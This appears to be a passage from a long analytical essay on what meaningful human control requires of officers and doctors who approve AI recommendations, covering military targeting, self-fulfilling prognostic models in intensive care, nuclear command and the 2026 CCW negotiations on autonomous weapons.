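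Killing insects is very different from killing people, and Blair and House doubt that physical distance is what matters. They think crews become more attached to a target when the picture is clearer and they watch for longer. A drone crew may watch a man with his family for days, whereas the rushed officer saw a marker on a map for eight seconds. By that reasoning she would feel very little, even though her approval killed nine people. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the US defence act for fiscal 2026 requires research on moral injury and other conditions among drone operators and the intelligence professionals who support them. That research may fill some of the gaps.

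### Whether a machine should take the burden

If approving deaths harms people, there is a case for letting machines decide instead. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) makes this case for tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy both. For example, a doctor has two dying patients and can save only one. Following Williams, Danaher compares this to wanting to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York. Someone who chooses Aruba still wishes to see New York. Similarly, the doctor still has an obligation to the patient she didn't save, and no argument removes the regret it leaves her with.

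Danaher says that people cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that the choice isn't tragic, by choosing and living with the consequences, or by handing the choice to someone else. Handing it over moves the distress to another person. Social media companies, for example, spare their users by paying moderators to look at traumatic material all day. A machine wouldn't suffer as the moderators do, so delegating to it does less harm. But people get this relief only if they accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the outcome.

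He limits this to cases where the choice is really tragic, the system is reliable, and people still make enough hard decisions to stay good at making them. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a similar concern about moral deskilling, and another that soldiers who can blame their software will take less care.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for the result. If a hospital's managers let a machine allocate its budget, they have still chosen how to make that decision. Danaher agrees that they are responsible for delegating, but he argues that delegating can be blameless and is separate from making the choice itself. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field don't decide where the boundary goes. He also thinks people expect too much responsibility for tragic choices.

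Danaher's argument doesn't support asking a person to approve what the machine proposes. Software does the comparing and weighing, but the approver is still left with the distress, much like the moderators. The mistake about the building also wasn't a tragic choice, because no obligation counted in favour of bombing two families. The officer would have refused if she had known they were there. Danaher's argument is stronger where a commander knows about the civilians and has to weigh their lives against those of people under rocket fire.

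Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that relieving the decision-maker of the moral weight of a decision can wrong the person whose life is at stake, even if the machine decides correctly. Someone who receives a life sentence, or learns that an insurer won't pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for their particular life. Susienka bases this on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people owe one another simply as persons. Judges and doctors owe it in a special way because of their roles, and a judge who merely reads out a program's sentence hasn't taken the decision on as her own.

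Susienka argues that a doctor who tells a family that a program recommends withdrawing life support must be able to say that she has thought about this patient and believes withdrawal is right. If she only passes on a percentage, no one has taken on the moral burden of the decision, even though the family has met a human being. Susienka therefore doubts that human sign-off is enough, particularly since people under pressure seldom overrule a machine.

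She admits that AI may sometimes be the best option, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer it. A patient might also reasonably prefer an accurate machine to a less accurate doctor who agonises over the case. Her argument is hard to extend to the duty officer, because she deliberately sets war aside and relies on relationships like the one between doctor and patient. The families in the building had no relationship with the officer, but they did have a claim on her to check who was inside, and it is hard to see how anyone could meet that claim without taking their lives seriously.

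Susienka and Danaher both think that somebody must attend carefully to what is at stake, but they disagree about whether that person must also make the decision and live with it. Danaher's wish to spare people that burden seems humane for choices that nobody could get right. But when the choice depends on facts that someone could check, relieving the officer of the burden would probably also relieve her of checking them.

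### If nobody feels it

Suppose the nine people die and the officer, the commander and the engineer all feel no agent-regret. The army may still pay compensation, but an insurer could do that. The relatives would have nobody who thinks, "I did this." The army would have nobody with a personal reason to keep asking why the building was on the list. The officer would also be mistaken about her own life, because she would not count these deaths among the things she had done.

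Several people act in a strike that an AI recommends, even if each can point to somebody else. The engineer may think that the officer made the decision, the officer that the software chose the building, and the commander that the officer had checked it. But the officer still approved the strike, and the commander still set the time limit. A firing squad's blank round hides the act in a similar way, because each shooter can think that he fired the blank.

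A strike in which nobody really acted would have to be something like an electrical fault launching a missile while the crew was asleep, and even then people would have connected the launcher to the circuit.

An approver can also lack regret because she doesn't know what she did. She might approve strikes on 400 buildings in a month and later hear that five were mistakes, without hearing which. She would know that she had probably killed civilians, but not who they were. Danaher allows that opaque systems can sometimes be preferable for tragic choices because they don't make the trade-offs explicit. For an approver, this opacity can hide the act as well as the reasons for it. Somebody should tell her which strikes were mistakes and who was inside the buildings before anyone concludes from her calm that she is callous or that the decision was never hers.

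## What changes when a decision cannot be undone

Somebody can tell an approver which of her strikes were mistakes only if the mistakes come to light, and a strike may destroy the evidence along with the building. A decision is irreversible if nothing that anyone does later can restore what it destroyed. This has three effects:

- Nobody can repair the outcome. An army can rebuild a house but can't bring back the people who died in it.
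- The victim can receive no amends. An innocent man who leaves prison after ten years won't get those years back, but he can still receive an apology and compensation. A dead man can receive neither.
- The mistake may stay hidden. Doctors who withdraw life support from a patient in a coma won't find out whether she would have woken.

These effects can occur separately. No one can make amends to the ten people killed in the Kabul strike of August 2021, but the Pentagon knows that it made a mistake. A recruiter who turns away the best applicant may never find out, although he could still hire her if he did. Withdrawing life support can have all three effects.

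Refusing a strike can also be irreversible, since rockets fired from a building that an officer spared may kill people the next morning. But she can often still approve the strike after refusing it, whereas she can't withdraw her approval once the bomb has landed.

### How sure an approver should be

Suppose that approving a recommendation brings a gain G if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong, while refusing brings neither. If p is the probability that the recommendation is right, approving is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero only if

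p > L / (L + G)

If the loss and the gain are equal, p must exceed 0.5. If the loss is five times the gain, p must exceed 0.83, and if it is 99 times the gain, p must exceed 0.99.

Irreversibility raises this threshold because repair and amends would otherwise reduce the loss, L. A bank that wrongly freezes a customer's account can release the money and apologise within a week, so it can reasonably act on a moderately strong suspicion of fraud. No later correction reduces the loss from bombing the wrong house. Hidden mistakes instead make estimates of p unreliable, because people usually base them on a record of past decisions.

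Even if the duty officer's score of 87 had meant an 87 per cent chance of being right, it would have justified the strike only on the lower of these two estimates of the loss. The best of the three reviewers in the earlier example approved a list that was 98.9 per cent right, which is still just short of 0.99. A commander who accepts lists that are 80 per cent right is in effect treating the harm of a wrong strike as at most four times the benefit of a right one.

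Even when a decision clears the threshold, the approver may do better to wait. Let p be 0.9, G be 1 and L be 5. Approving now is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose the officer could instead wait and find out for certain, but the delay would reduce the value of either outcome by 0.1. Nine times in ten she would approve the strike and gain 1, and otherwise she would refuse and lose nothing more. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, twice as much as approving now. Waiting is better as long as the loss from delay is less than 0.5, the average loss from approving without checking.

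Checks rarely bring certainty, but if this one caught only half of the wrong proposals, waiting would still be worth 0.55. If L were only 1, however, approving at once would be worth 0.8, the same as waiting for certain knowledge. Waiting can also do too much harm, as it might in the town under rocket fire.

Doctors already reason somewhat like this. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends delaying any decision to withdraw treatment for at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury, according to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* covers patients with prolonged seizures. Its panel agreed that most patients and families would find a long period of uncertainty far less bad than a wrong prediction that led to the death of someone who might have recovered. The panel therefore wanted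 strong evidence for any predictor before recommending that doctors consider it when they advise families.

### Whether deaths belong in the calculation

Many people will object that it is wrong to weigh deaths against gains in this way. If a strike kills a family and protects a town, the town's safety does not compensate the family. On this view, killing innocent people can be wrong even when the calculation favours it, and giving L a number hides this.

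Making L infinite would not capture the objection, because the threshold would then be 1. Nobody is ever completely certain, so no one could approve a strike or a withdrawal of treatment. A pacifist might welcome the ban on strikes, but the same reasoning would forbid people to drive lorries, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

The objection does show that clearing the threshold isn't enough. Suppose a commander approves a list of 1,000 buildings that is 99.5 per cent right. The calculation supports approval even if L is 99 times G. But if he could have sent someone to check the buildings, the people in the five wrongly listed ones can fairly complain that nobody looked at theirs. It seems best to treat the threshold as a minimum. An officer who falls short of it should refuse, and one who clears it still owes the people in the building whatever checks she can make.

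The objection is weaker in intensive care, because the same patient bears most of the burden of further treatment and most of the loss if a possible recovery is missed. But patients differ in how they would weigh the two. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes cut-offs such as a 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent chance of recovery as arbitrary, and adds that a patient may reasonably want a treatment that will very probably fail if the alternative is certain death.

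### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

An approver needs a reasonable estimate of p to use the threshold. In intensive care, acting on an estimate can destroy the evidence needed to test it. Suppose a model predicts a poor outcome for a patient in a coma. Doctors withdraw life support, she dies, and the prediction counts as correct. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The prediction may well have been right, but her death is not evidence of that, because she would have died after the withdrawal even if it was wrong.

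The problem doesn't depend on AI. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 people who were unresponsive after doctors in Pittsburgh resuscitated them. For 1,431 of them, nobody could observe what full treatment would have achieved. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and their doctors may have held back some treatments. Three or four experts reviewed each case, then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

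In 913 cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1 per cent or more, but that doesn't mean that 913 people would have recovered. All the experts put it at 1 per cent or more in only 227 cases, and at 10 per cent or more in only 18. The experts had also trained in hospitals where such patients usually die after treatment is withdrawn, so they may share the bias that the study was meant to detect. Even a small chance of recovery doesn't show that stopping treatment was wrong, because families may reasonably consider the quality of life that would follow.

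Of all 2,391 patients, 26 per cent had a good outcome. If all of the 1,431 had been able to recover, the figure would have been 86 per cent. The share who could have had a good outcome is probably much closer to 26 per cent, but nobody can work it out from the deaths. Doctors normally improve their judgment by finding out when they were wrong, but here, as Elmer and colleagues explain, each death seems to confirm the pessimism that led to it.

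A model trained on such records learns from the same deaths. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, which concerns patients with acute brain injuries, warns that a model may learn past habits of limiting treatment as well as patients' biological risk. Retraining can make this worse. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance. This patient and others with the same history go without it and die. After engineers retrain the model on these deaths, it predicts a 0 per cent chance for the next such patient. The hospital would never find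 out whether ECMO had improved enough in the meantime to save some of them.

Checking a model's accuracy after a hospital starts using it may not reveal the harm it causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. Suppose that when everyone had radiotherapy, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. If survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20 per cent without treatment, the gap between the groups doubles, and the model appears better at predicting who will survive.

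Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which a hospital gives two groups of patients a treatment that helps both. They prove that if the hospital then withholds the treatment from the group for which a model predicts worse outcomes, the model will look at least as good as before. A model can also look worse because it helped patients. Balcarcel and colleagues describe software that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If doctors respond and prevent the fall, the warning looks like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly choosing which hospitals or units use a model and comparing how their patients fare, since this measures the benefit to patients instead of the model's accuracy.

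The best test of a grim prediction comes from patients whose treatment continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 people in eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. They excluded anyone whose doctors had withdrawn treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of the 101 had good outcomes, and none of those tested had shown two or more of the recognised bad signs, such as missing eye reflexes or severely abnormal brain activity, within 14 days. This suggests that doctors who combine several tests can identify many hopeless cases correctly. But the sample is small. Even if 5 per cent of patients who can recover show two bad signs, a group of 33 would include no such patient nearly one time in five.

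Other mistakes surface by accident. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* mentions patients who recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawing treatment to allow for organ donation. *Brain Dead or Alive* reports on a man whose first hospital had given his family a grim prognosis. He turned out to have intermittent seizures and untreated infections, and improved once doctors treated both.

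A military force would create the same loop if it recorded that every building it destroyed had been a weapons store and trained its software on those records. It could learn more from the proposals its officers refused, because those buildings are still standing and it can keep watching them.

### Nuclear launch

In 1983, a Soviet warning system appeared to detect an incoming strike from the United States. The officer on duty correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned, as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* recounts. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, was responsible for reporting an attack, not approving a launch, but his report would have gone to the people who could approve one. The system showed only a handful of missiles, and he could disbelieve it because he had independent reason to expect far more in a real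 first strike.

Seven nuclear-armed states now endorse some form of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In May 2026 the United States pledged to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Russia said in 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role, but it opposes using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define it. China's 2025 white paper on arms control calls for humans to take ultimate responsibility. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Britain, France and Pakistan have also declared support for the principle.

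These statements do not specify what the human would do. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what states mean by "human-in-the-loop" or "human control". Governments readily disavow algorithms that launch missiles by themselves but have not formally committed to renouncing them, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

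Meanwhile, AI is entering the work that precedes a decision. Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. His *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) calls a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because commanders under pressure may receive a menu of options generated by an algorithm. A president who picked from such a menu would be ratifying an option the algorithm had generated, much like the duty officer.

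Kimball also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would make it safer to wait. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a numerical limit on the acceptable probability of an accidental launch. A limit would make governments state how much risk they accept, but it would be very hard to show that a system met it. Even with a one in a hundred chance of an accident each year, a country would have about a two in three chance of going forty years without one.

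### Regret and the irrevocable past

People often value regret because it helps them choose better next time. The unhurried officer can resolve to open the images in future. But the unlucky officer already decided as well as anyone could have, and a doctor who followed every guideline may have no better rule to adopt. If regret were useful only for learning, theirs would be pointless. Some philosophers think people shouldn't regret a decision that was justified by the reasons they had at the time.

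Williams's idea of agent-regret allows a different answer. An act is a particular event in one person's life, and once it is over, she cannot take it back or do it again. The unlucky officer may approve another strike tomorrow that goes well, but it will be a different strike. Her regret can be a painful awareness that she approved the first one and can no longer have a life in which she did something else.

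Every act is irrevocable, even when its outcome can be repaired. A girl who kicks a ball through a neighbour's greenhouse can't take back the kick, but once the glass is replaced she has little left to regret. When nobody can repair the outcome, the wish to make amends can't be fulfilled, which may be one reason regret over a death lasts so long. Zhou (2026), in a thesis on why agent-regret persists, argues that it centres on an inextricable first-personal relation between the agent and what they did. If that is right, an inquiry that clears an officer who approved a strike can remove her guilt, but she will still be the person who approved it.

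The officer has something to regret because nine people died. Most unrepeatable acts deserve no regret, so the fact that her act is past explains only why doing better next time can't settle her regret.

A doctor who approves the withdrawal of life support knows that the decision was hers and that the patient died after it, but she may not know whether she cut short a recovery or only a slow death. In 686 of the cases that Elmer and colleagues examined, the experts disagreed about whether the patient had even a 1 per cent chance of recovery. Her colleagues can truthfully tell her that she followed the guidelines, but they don't know whether the patient would have woken either.

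## What meaningful human control requires of someone who only approves

The governments that promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons have not said what that human must be able to do. In 2013, Article 36, a small British campaign group, made a similar complaint about other weapons. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 asked what kind of control it meant, and proposed that states require "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. Diplomats soon adopted the phrase, perhaps partly because they could support it before agreeing on what it meant.

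Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the researcher Heather Roff made the idea more precise in a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They began with two arrangements they thought most people would reject: a machine using force with no human control, and a person pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, without understanding the situation. So the phrase has long applied to approvers as well as autonomous weapons. Moyes and Roff thought that control required predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who will be held to account.

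### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which depends on whether a person's way of deciding responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply that test to a whole system, which includes people and institutions as well as machines. They set two conditions:

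- Tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- Tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

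Neither condition requires anyone to be near the trigger. A lift door that reopens when it touches someone's hand does what its designers intended, even though nobody is operating it.

The duty officer's system consists of the software, the officer, the aircraft and the procedures that connect them. Presumably the people who run it want to destroy weapons stores and spare civilians. In the rushed officer's case, the system fails the tracking condition because the photograph of the children couldn't reach anyone who would have acted on it. In the unhurried officer's case, the photograph could have stopped the strike, but she didn't open it. One unopened file might be a lapse in a system that usually meets the condition. If most officers skip the files, the system doesn't track the presence of children, whatever the procedures require.

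A system can also satisfy the tracking condition without help from its approver. Suppose engineers gave the software each morning's photographs and it reliably removed any building with children in the yard from its recommendations. The system would respond to the children's presence even if the officer approved everything on her screen. Her approval improves tracking only if she notices reasons that the software misses.

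The unlucky officer's system also missed the two families, but no system responds to every relevant fact, so tracking has to be a matter of degree. Her system would have tracked better if somebody had watched the building overnight.

It is harder to say whose reasons the system should track. A commander who cares little about civilians could set a low threshold for proposing targets, and the system might then carry out his wishes perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that his wishes aren't the relevant moral reasons, but then somebody has to decide which reasons are. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2020), Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale from an operator's immediate intentions to the long-term aims of a society. An officer may want to clear her queue before her shift ends, while the law requires her to verify each target.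 For weapons, the laws of war provide a minimum list of reasons that a system must track.

An approver can fail the tracing condition in two ways. She may misunderstand the system, for instance by reading a score of 87 as an 87 per cent chance of being right. Or she may misunderstand her own role, for instance by treating her approval as a formality because her superiors have assured her that analysts already checked every building.

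The necessary understanding may also be divided among several people. The engineers may know how often the software is wrong but not that officers have eight seconds to review each proposal. The commander may know about the eight seconds but not the error rate, and the officer may know only that she is supposed to press a button. Each might be competent, yet nobody understands both what the system can do and how the force is using it.

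The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, so the commander could satisfy it by learning the error rate and accepting that he will have to answer for the strikes. The rushed officer's approval would then contribute nothing to control.

### Whether people can keep the judgment that control requires

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people who work with AI weapons can stay in control of them in any morally adequate sense. Her argument, from a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control, runs roughly as follows:

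1. To control violence in a morally meaningful way, a person must be able to see what is at stake, hesitate and refuse.
2. People keep these abilities only if they have room to use them.
3. AI targeting systems take away that room, because they present human beings as patterns in data and work at a pace that leaves little time for doubt.
4. So people who work within these systems gradually become less able to control them.

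If Schwarz is right, a force can't assume that a good officer will stay good while working with the software. An officer who opens every file in January may only be glancing at the scores by June, without noticing that she has changed. An inspector who found in January that the system satisfied both tracking and tracing would therefore have to check again later.

The experiments on AI advice partly support her argument, since many people abandoned their own answers when the AI gave a different one. But the West Point cadets deferred less than the public did, so deference may depend on training. None of these experiments followed people through months of work with a targeting system, which her argument is about.

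One reply is that step 3 describes how armed forces run these systems, and they could run them differently. Just as airline pilots practise flying by hand to keep the skill, officers could assess some buildings without the software, look at the evidence before they see the score, and find out who was inside the buildings they approved. Schwarz could answer that armed forces buy this software because it is fast, and would drop such exercises as soon as a war became intense. That is a serious difficulty, but it seems to show a need for rules that a busy commander can't waive, not that control is impossible. Her argument also suggests that officers shouldn't certify their own judgment, since someone whose judgment has declined may not notice.

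### What an approver needs

For an approval to improve tracking, the facts that make a strike wrong have to reach the approver, and she has to be able to act on them. For the strike to trace back to her, she has to understand the system and her own role. And if Schwarz is right, these abilities need maintenance. An approver therefore needs seven things, each of which takes time or people:

| What she needs | What can happen without it | What it costs in speed |
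|---|---|---|
| Time | She approves by reflex | Minutes on every proposal |
| Evidence independent of the recommendation | She checks the software's selection against itself | Another sensor or analyst has to look, which can take hours |
| Competence | She misreads the score, or mistakes a bakery for a weapons store | Little on each proposal, but training beforehand and regular practice without the software |
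| Real authority to refuse without penalty | She sees the problem and approves anyway | Some sound targets wait or escape |
| A say over the options | She has to bomb the building tonight or drop it, when watching it until morning would be better | Planners have to prepare alternatives |
| A limited caseload | Her attention fades during the shift | Fewer strikes for each officer, or more officers |
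| Knowledge of results | She repeats mistakes that nobody has told her about | No delay before a strike, but analysts who look back at old strikes can't look for new targets |

Evidence is independent if it could reveal a mistake that the software has made. Suppose an officer reviews a list containing 100 wrong targets, and she catches 70 per cent of mistakes when she has independent evidence. With such evidence for every target, she approves 30 of the 100. If 60 of the mistakes come from one outdated satellite image and her file contains the same image, she can't catch those 60 however long she studies the file. She catches 28 of the other 40 at the same rate, and so approves 72 wrong targets.

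An officer's authority to refuse a proposal requires that staff can't simply ask other officers until one approves it. Suppose each officer refuses 80 per cent of wrong proposals, and staff pass every refused proposal to a second officer and then, if necessary, to a third. If the officers judge independently, at least one of them will approve 49 per cent of the wrong proposals, compared with 20 per cent if the first refusal were final. A second opinion makes sense only when somebody has found new evidence or answered the first officer's objection.

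A say over the options means being able to request a different time, a smaller weapon or continued surveillance. This matters because the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. An approver who can only accept or reject can't take most of those precautions herself. Giving her choices that don't affect the outcome, like the pseudo-choices that worried the researchers in the delivery-drone experiment, wouldn't help. She should also be able to question the criteria, for instance by telling the engineers that the software keeps listing bakeries.

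A rough example shows how much staff time these checks would take. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes on the evidence before she sees the score and five minutes comparing her view with the software's, and one proposal in five needs a twenty-minute call to an analyst. Each proposal then takes nineteen minutes on average. If breaks and reports on earlier strikes take two hours of an eight-hour shift, she can review about 19 proposals. A list of 1,000 would need about 53 officers for one shift, whereas a single officer could rush through it in the same shift by spending 29 seconds on each proposal.

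A force that can spare the officers can still approve 1,000 proposals in a day, but each strike is delayed by nineteen minutes. That delay hardly matters if the target is a weapons store that has stood in the same place for months, but it is far too long if the target is a rocket launcher that will fire in two minutes. An approver who had only two minutes could check very little, so in such cases people have to exercise most of their control beforehand, by deciding what the system may attack, where and for how long. Saying so would be more honest than having somebody press a button and calling that human control.

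### Rules for weapons that have no approver

Diplomats have discussed human control of weapons for twelve years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

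The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". The duty officer intervenes when she approves a strike, so software whose proposals a person must approve appears to fall outside the definition.

The draft recommends that a human assess whether using an autonomous weapon is lawful, and that the people responsible be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting where and how long it operates and how many attacks it makes. It also calls for realistic testing, trained personnel, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. The rushed officer could have used nearly all of these safeguards. Oddly, they don't cover her, because the draft recommends them for weapons that can attack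 without an approver.

The definition could even give a state a reason to appoint approvers who do nothing useful, because it doesn't specify how much a human has to do to count as intervening. A state might argue that an operator with a map and eight seconds to decide is enough to exempt its weapon from the additional safeguards. Existing humanitarian law would still apply to every strike she approved.

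Shortly before the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, In den Bosch put on record how the group understood its definition, according to a United Nations transcript. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that neither a system's primary function nor its intended purpose makes any difference.

This brings some approvers' systems within the definition. Suppose the duty officer's system controls an uncrewed aircraft. Her commander can switch it to a mode in which strikes go ahead after sixty seconds, so it can attack without anyone's approval. On In den Bosch's reading, it would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even on nights when an officer approves every strike. The final report would still exclude a program that can only send people a list of proposals, however little those people check.

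In den Bosch also explained that "specific group of targets" in the definition means targets that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular enemy formation. If people choose only a general category of targets and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system remains within the definition.

This explanation doesn't settle whether an officer determines a target when she approves a formation that software picked out. If approval is enough, she does. If determining a target takes judgment, the unlucky officer determined hers but the rushed officer didn't. The second reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because under the first, a state could turn a machine's choice into a human one by asking somebody to click.

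### "Control and human judgement"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the final report calls for "control and human judgement". A week later, In den Bosch used the same expression when he presented the report to a preparatory committee, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Neither phrase includes the word "meaningful". An event alongside the September talks had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the meeting page of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

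A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates argued about the new order during the last week of talks. Israel supported it because "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, could suggest that a human must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Britain also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one of the many kinds of control that armed forces use. The United States had objected in 2025 to joining the two terms "in a single package", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

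Norway was very sceptical but willing to accept the change if the rest of the text preserved Norway's understanding of human control. Pakistan complained that putting "human" before "judgment" but not before "control" could suggest that a machine might control itself. It also thought judgment should come first, since people work out what the law requires and then use control to carry it out.

Another dispute from the same debate matters more for an approver than the order of the words. The proposed wording allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that the attack would comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a state could make this determination in good faith and then have no further obligation, even if it could not restrain the weapon. Bangladesh and Nigeria feared that human involvement could become procedural or nominal. Norway wanted people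 to remain able to act on their judgments and to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

Ireland had already proposed similar wording, and Singapore had objected that it would be impossible to apply in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human could hardly intervene usefully. Norway replied that whenever the law requires someone to make a judgment, the wording requires that the person be able to apply the result to the weapon, not that they have constant direct control. This seems reasonable, and it applies equally to an officer who approves strikes. If the law requires her to verify a target before she approves it, she needs the means to do so at that moment.

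Pakistan also distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. The difference matters because the United States had rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports. The rushed officer could spend her eight seconds in good faith and with great care and still have no way of finding out about the children. She might then have done everything the American wording requires, but under Norway's wording something would still be missing, and her superiors would be responsible for supplying it.

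Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted to restore a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself, which the Chair's suggestions that week had left out. Norway called the limit a very practical way to keep a weapon's behaviour in line with what its commanders intended, because somebody would have to reauthorise the weapon after a certain number of attacks. A limit on an approver's caseload would serve a similar purpose, but the delegates were discussing weapons that attack without a person approving each attack.

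States also disagree about how much the final report binds anyone. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. The day before adoption, In den Bosch had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law, because some delegations thought its "shall" sounded like a treaty, according to that day's transcript. Austria said afterwards that the result was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise found that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

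### Two more years of talks

The treaty's members did not agree to negotiate one at their Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Instead, they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. The legal news service Jurist reports that they won't decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

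The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. It had told the preparatory committee in September that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. A state could then decide that an officer who has eight seconds to approve a recommendation is exercising control.

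Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

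The ICRC told the expert group that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It doesn't think the law always requires a human to control the weapon directly. It also wants two rules that the draft lacked, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes this ban because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

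The second proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are military only because of how they are used, and that use can end. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that still treated the bus as a target would attack civilians.

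The unlucky officer's building was one such case. It was a military target only while it held weapons, and by the time of the strike it had become a home. The ICRC's proposal would stop an autonomous weapon from attacking such a building, but it would not stop a program from recommending the building to an officer. If a target that can change overnight is too risky for a machine to attack by itself, a person who approves an attack on it needs recent evidence of how people are using it, and surveillance from the previous evening may not be recent enough.

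The American position rests on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version, now due for an update, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and mandates realistic testing and legal reviews. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon chose the word "appropriate" to avoid setting a single threshold. A system that shoots down drones under heavy attack may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition circling over a crowded city in search of a target.

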